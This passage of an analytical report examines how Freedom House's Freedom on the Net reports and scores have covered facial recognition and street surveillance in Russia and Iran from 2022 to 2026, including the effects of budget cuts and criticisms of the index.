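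Holistic Resilience's *Street Surveillance and Identity Discovery in the Islamic Republic* (2025) is more skeptical, concluding that full facial recognition on Iran's streets remains "technically out of reach". It describes a gradual shift from enforcement by people to a mixed system of CCTV, phone records, national identity databases and some AI tools. It says the authorities make up for what the cameras can't do by linking records they already hold.

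The two findings are compatible, because a university can run facial recognition at its entrance in a country that cannot run it across a city. The disagreement is with Freedom House's stronger claim, made in 2023 and 2024, that the authorities were already using the technology to pick out unveiled women during the protests.

That claim is worth taking seriously. Iran has a national collection of face images, officials announced that they would search it, and the Guards reportedly bought suitable equipment. Matching software is also widely available, so the main obstacles are probably poor camera images, the size of the database and the difficulty of connecting the two. Those obstacles could shrink quickly, so what was "out of reach" in December 2025 may not remain so for long. The police also have no obvious reason to tell a woman how they found her.

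On the other hand, officials have a reason to exaggerate. A woman who believes that any camera can identify her may cover her hair even if none of them can, so announcing the system is useful to the authorities long before it works. A warning texted to a woman on foot does not prove that facial recognition was used, even though there was no number plate to read, because IMSI catchers like those in Isfahan could have identified her phone. Stronger evidence would be a leaked contract with technical details, a police file that records a face search, or a series of cases in which police identified women who had no phone or car with them and had posted no pictures.

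Other governments' assessments do little to resolve this. The summary of the US State Department's *2023 Country Report on Human Rights Practices* mentions "enhanced means for enforcing the mandatory dress code" without specifying them. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025), updated in January 2026, reports no evidence that Iran monitors the online activity of all its citizens. That judgment does not address what street cameras can do, though it is consistent with selective surveillance.

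Iran probably uses facial recognition at some controlled entrances and may be able to search for individual faces in its identity records. It is unproven that Iran routinely identifies unveiled passers-by this way. Vehicle-based methods have the best evidence of large-scale use.

### Enforcement after the 2026 protests and war

Even before 2026, enforcement was uneven. Freedom House's 2025 report noted that a growing number of women openly defied the rules, and the government had shelved its own hijab law. Still, the US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* records new cases of officers enforcing the rules violently that year. In October 2025 the Tehran head of the virtue-promotion body announced that he had some 80,000 trained volunteers to watch over dress and behavior, which suggests that the cameras could not yet identify everyone.

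The crackdown on the January 2026 protests and the war that began in February then changed the authorities' priorities, at least for a time. Vesteinsson describes mass killings, around 50,000 people imprisoned and long internet shutdowns, but does not mention the dress rules. It is unclear whether the police have since resumed sending warnings on the scale of 2023. The shutdowns would not necessarily have stopped the warnings, since text messages and the vehicle register do not depend on the global internet.

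## How the country findings reach the global reports

Few of the details in the Russia and Iran country reports reach the global report. A finding can get there by changing the country's score, which Freedom House compares with other countries' scores and with earlier years, or because staff choose it as an example in the essay.

Freedom House mostly compares scores by ranking the countries and counting how many countries' scores rose or fell. In the 2025 essay, it also compared scores on individual questions over fifteen years and found that the score for the question on manipulation of online information had declined most consistently.

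Freedom House also counts the countries where a particular practice occurs. In 2025, it found that people in at least 57 of 72 countries had faced arrest or prison for what they expressed online. The country pages have yes-or-no entries for some of these practices. The 2025 page for Iran has four, covering restricted networks, blocked websites, pro-government commentators and arrested users. None covers facial recognition, so there is no ready-made count of the countries that use it.

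The essay's examples depend on its theme and the year's news. One example of police technology in the 2025 essay is from Serbia, where authorities used Cellebrite tools to search journalists' and activists' phones during mass protests. Serbia dropped from Free to Partly Free that year. A camera network that has operated for years in a country already rated Not Free is a less obvious choice.

### Facial recognition in the four essays

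Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, says in its opening passage that "massive datasets are paired with facial scans to identify and track prodemocracy protesters". The sentence names no country. The Russia reports would support it even with the Russia Day figure corrected from 67 to 43, because they describe police detaining protesters with the help of the metro's system. The Iran report would be weaker support, because its claim about women at the protests cites only one article, which was mainly about a plan.

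Iran also had the worst decline in that edition. In the key findings, Freedom House attributed the decline to internet shutdowns, the blocking of WhatsApp and Instagram, and increased surveillance during the protests. The country report supports the surveillance claim, but mostly with evidence on phones and encrypted communications. A reader who had seen news of Iran's "smart" cameras could easily assume that Freedom House meant those cameras.

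Freedom House's *The Struggle for Trust Online* (2024) was mainly about elections. Its press release, *Election Meddling and a Growing Assault on Free Expression Online* (2024), led with censorship and manipulation before votes, and with the record 43 countries where people were attacked or killed in retaliation for online speech or activism. Neither subject has much to do with street cameras. The main new facial recognition case in that year's Russia report was the detention of people after they attended Aleksey Navalny's funeral in person. The flogging of Roya Heshmati in Iran would have fitted the theme of retaliation better, but there is no sign that police used facial recognition to find her.

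In its 2025 essay, Freedom House did not mention facial recognition in Russia or Iran. It found that Russia had the steepest fifteen-year decline in internet freedom of all the countries it covered, and attributed this to growing technical censorship, especially under the 2019 Sovereign Internet Law. It reported that in the latest year Russia blocked the messaging app Signal, slowed YouTube and began sporadic mobile internet shutdowns. For Iran, it discussed a national AI platform designed to work even if the country disconnects from the global internet, and a parliamentary vote to ban the satellite service Starlink. It mentioned face scans only when discussing age checks, such as those under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act.

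The essay's account of Russia's decline omits Moscow's camera network, although the city built it during those fifteen years. That year's abridged Russia report did not mention facial recognition either.

The 2026 essay features Russia and Iran far more prominently, but as examples of countries cutting themselves off from the global internet. Vesteinsson describes Iran's shutdown of about 88 days and a Russian register of websites that providers must keep available during shutdowns. He also cites a finding by RKS Global, which studied Moscow's cameras in 2024, that many mainstream Russian services check whether their users are on a VPN (a tool for getting around censorship). The essay's closest reference to street surveillance in Russia is a photograph of an Interior Ministry officer taking a picture of an activist near the parliament in July 2025, and the caption does not mention facial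 recognition.

Face scans again come up only in connection with age checks. Vesteinsson's presentation at the October 22 launch, published in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026), also mentioned them only in that context. Age checks carry their own privacy risks, but they are not evidence of how police in Moscow or Tehran use cameras.

### What the scores show

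Country findings that the global report's essay leaves out could still reach the report through the scores, but the scores have reflected almost nothing about cameras.

| Edition | Russia, total | Russia, C5 (of 6) | Iran, total | Iran, C5 (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 23 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2023 | 21 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2024 | 20 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2025 | 17 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| 2026 | 16 | – | 9 | – |

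Iran International also reported Iran's 2024 total, which was the third lowest, after China's and Myanmar's. For 2026, Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026) reports that Iran's total fell from 13 to 9, and VPNLab.io's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026), a news item on a site about VPNs, gives the totals for both countries. The dashes are there because the global report does not break the 2026 totals down by question.

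Russia lost six points between the 2022 and 2025 editions, but none on C5, the question on state surveillance. It also lost no points on C5 in 2022, when it led the global decline according to The Star's *Study* (2022).

Russia lost one more point in 2026. The point more likely came from the question on government control over connectivity than from C5, where Russia had only one point left. Russia still had 2 of 6 points on the connectivity question in 2025, and Vesteinsson describes extensive mobile shutdowns since then, including one in Moscow that lasted 19 days.

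Iran's C5 score changed once, falling from 1 to 0, the lowest possible score, in the 2023 edition. The reason was phone surveillance, not cameras, and the drop accounted for one of the five points Iran lost that year.

Cameras could still lower the totals indirectly. If people avoid protests because they expect metro cameras to flag them, researchers might take a point off B8, which covers people's ability to mobilize. Russia and Iran each scored 2 out of 6 on B8 in 2025. But B8 also covers blocked messaging apps and arrests of organizers, among other things, so readers could not tell from a lower score alone that cameras were the cause.

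### Iran's fall from 13 to 9

At the launch, Vesteinsson said that "brutal repression of the Iranian people" and restrictions on the internet drove Iran's decline, Hendrix reports. The 2025 country report narrows down where the four points could have come from. Iran had points left on only seven questions:

| Question | Points in 2025 | Relevant events in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 5 of 6 | War and long shutdowns |
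| Affordability | 1 of 3 | Global access at five times the normal price |
| Control over connectivity | 2 of 6 | Shutdowns of 20 and about 88 days |
| Self-censorship | 1 of 4 | Mass arrests, some over social media posts |
| Diversity of information | 1 of 4 | Most people cut off from global sources |
| Ability to mobilize | 2 of 6 | Crackdown on the January protests |
| Anonymity and encryption | 1 of 4 | Paid global access required consent to surveillance |

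The question on connectivity, which covers the shutdowns, could account for at most two of the four points, so the rest must have come from other questions. The events in the table come from Vesteinsson's essay, which does not say which scores fell, so matching them to questions is an inference.

The killings and mass imprisonment could do little to change Iran's total score, because Iran already scored 0 on the questions about punishment for online activity and violence against users. They could affect the total only through other questions, such as those on self-censorship and mobilization.

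Near the bottom of the scale, the total therefore depends heavily on whether the internet works. Eight of Iran's 13 points in 2025 were for access and only one was for user rights. Such a government can gain a point by shutting down the network less often, as Iran did in 2025, even while it watches people in the street more closely. Freedom House gave China and Myanmar the lowest scores in 2025, at 9 each. Iran's score has now also fallen to 9, with no change in C5.

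### What the budget cuts removed

The 2024 edition is the last with full-length country reports. Freedom House abridged the Iran and Russia reports in 2025, citing "ongoing budget constraints", and the 2026 reports are abridged too. The 2025 Iran report has five short items on key developments, each linked to one question. The other 16 questions have a score but no explanation.

For background, Freedom House refers readers of the abridged Iran report to the previous year's full report. That report mistakenly states that the Hijab and Chastity Bill was in force, and it contains the poorly sourced sentence on facial recognition at the protests. A full-length update might have corrected both.

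The 2026 edition covers 38 countries, down from 72. Hendrix reports that this reduced the share of the world's internet users covered from 89 percent to about 71 percent. Vesteinsson writes that Freedom House selected the 38 countries to cover a range of regions, types of government and internet controls. Russia and Iran are both still included, so their scores continue without a gap.

Comparisons between whole editions are less reliable. Scores fell in 28 of 72 countries in 2025 (39 percent) and in 16 of 38 in 2026 (42 percent), but the difference could reflect which countries Freedom House kept in the 2026 edition. The PDF version of the 2025 global report also has 27 declines, while the web version has 28. Neither problem affects the finding that Iran's score fell sharply, because that finding compares Iran only with itself.

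The cuts also mean that a practice's absence from a report isn't reliable evidence that it has ended. The abridged 2025 reports on Russia and Iran no longer mentioned facial recognition, but evidence of it continued to come from the UN mission on Iran and, for St. Petersburg, from the EU's asylum agency.

An unchanged score is weak evidence of whether a practice has continued or ended. If Moscow switched off every camera, Russia could still score 1 on C5 because of its surveillance of phones and internet traffic. Better evidence that a practice had ended would be a court order that police obeyed, or a long run of protests at which monitors such as OVD-Info recorded no camera-based detentions. A fall in detentions alone would be ambiguous, because it could also mean that fewer people dared to protest.

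### Criticisms of the index

Critics of Freedom House's indices often raise its funding first. The Star's *Myanmar and China have lowest internet freedom* (2024) described the organization as "funded by the US Congress but run independently". Russia and Iran are adversaries of the United States, so a reader may reasonably wonder whether American money makes their scores harsher. Freedom House says its donors have no influence over the content.

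Freedom House's treatment of the United States is a partial test of its independence. The US score fell by three points in the 2025 edition and stayed at 73 in 2026, with Vesteinsson citing surveillance of activists and the prosecution of online journalists. But the State Department had ended its grant during the 2025 edition's coverage period, so the lower score is weaker evidence of independence than it would have been if the funding had continued.

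Funding matters less for the surveillance findings than for the scores. For example, readers can check the figure of 43 people detained by police in the metro on a particular day against OVD-Info's. A funder's preferences would more plausibly affect which subjects get attention, or whether a doubtful case gets 1 point or 2.

That last judgment bears on a second criticism, ITIF's complaint that the method is opaque. Freedom House relies mainly on common guidelines and repeated reviews to answer it. At the launch, Vesteinsson described the aim as examining "the real world experiences of people in a given country", which a count of laws or blocked websites would not capture. This is a fair defense of using judgment, but it does little to explain why a country received 1 instead of 2. The defense is also weaker since staff replaced outside authors in 2025.

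Relying on news organizations and activist groups is a more serious problem for the passages on cameras. For example, the figure of seven draft-evasion arrests appears in BBC Russian, Human Rights Watch and Freedom House, but all three draw on the same set of original reports. Groups such as Roskomsvoboda also campaign against the technology they document, though they are often the only ones collecting cases.

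Freedom House's best defense is its footnotes, which let readers trace a claim to its origin. It also corrects some mistakes openly. The 2025 essay, for instance, has a note correcting the number of Free countries with improved scores from two to three. But the wrong Russia Day figure appeared in two successive country reports, so readers cannot count on Freedom House to catch errors.

Checking facts inside Russia has become more dangerous. In May 2024, Russia designated Freedom House an "undesirable" organization. Under Russian law, people who take part in such an organization's activities risk a fine and, if they do it again, prison. A lawyer in Moscow who reviews a draft, or a protester who describes being stopped in the metro, could reasonably fear prosecution for helping with the report.

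The designation came in the last month of the 2024 edition's coverage period, so the 2025 edition was the first to cover a full year under it. The experts from Russia who worked on the 2025 edition asked to remain anonymous. Freedom House can still use published work by exiled journalists and groups abroad, but they also depend on people in Russia who are willing to talk. More money would allow Freedom House to publish full-length reports again, but it would not make those people safer.
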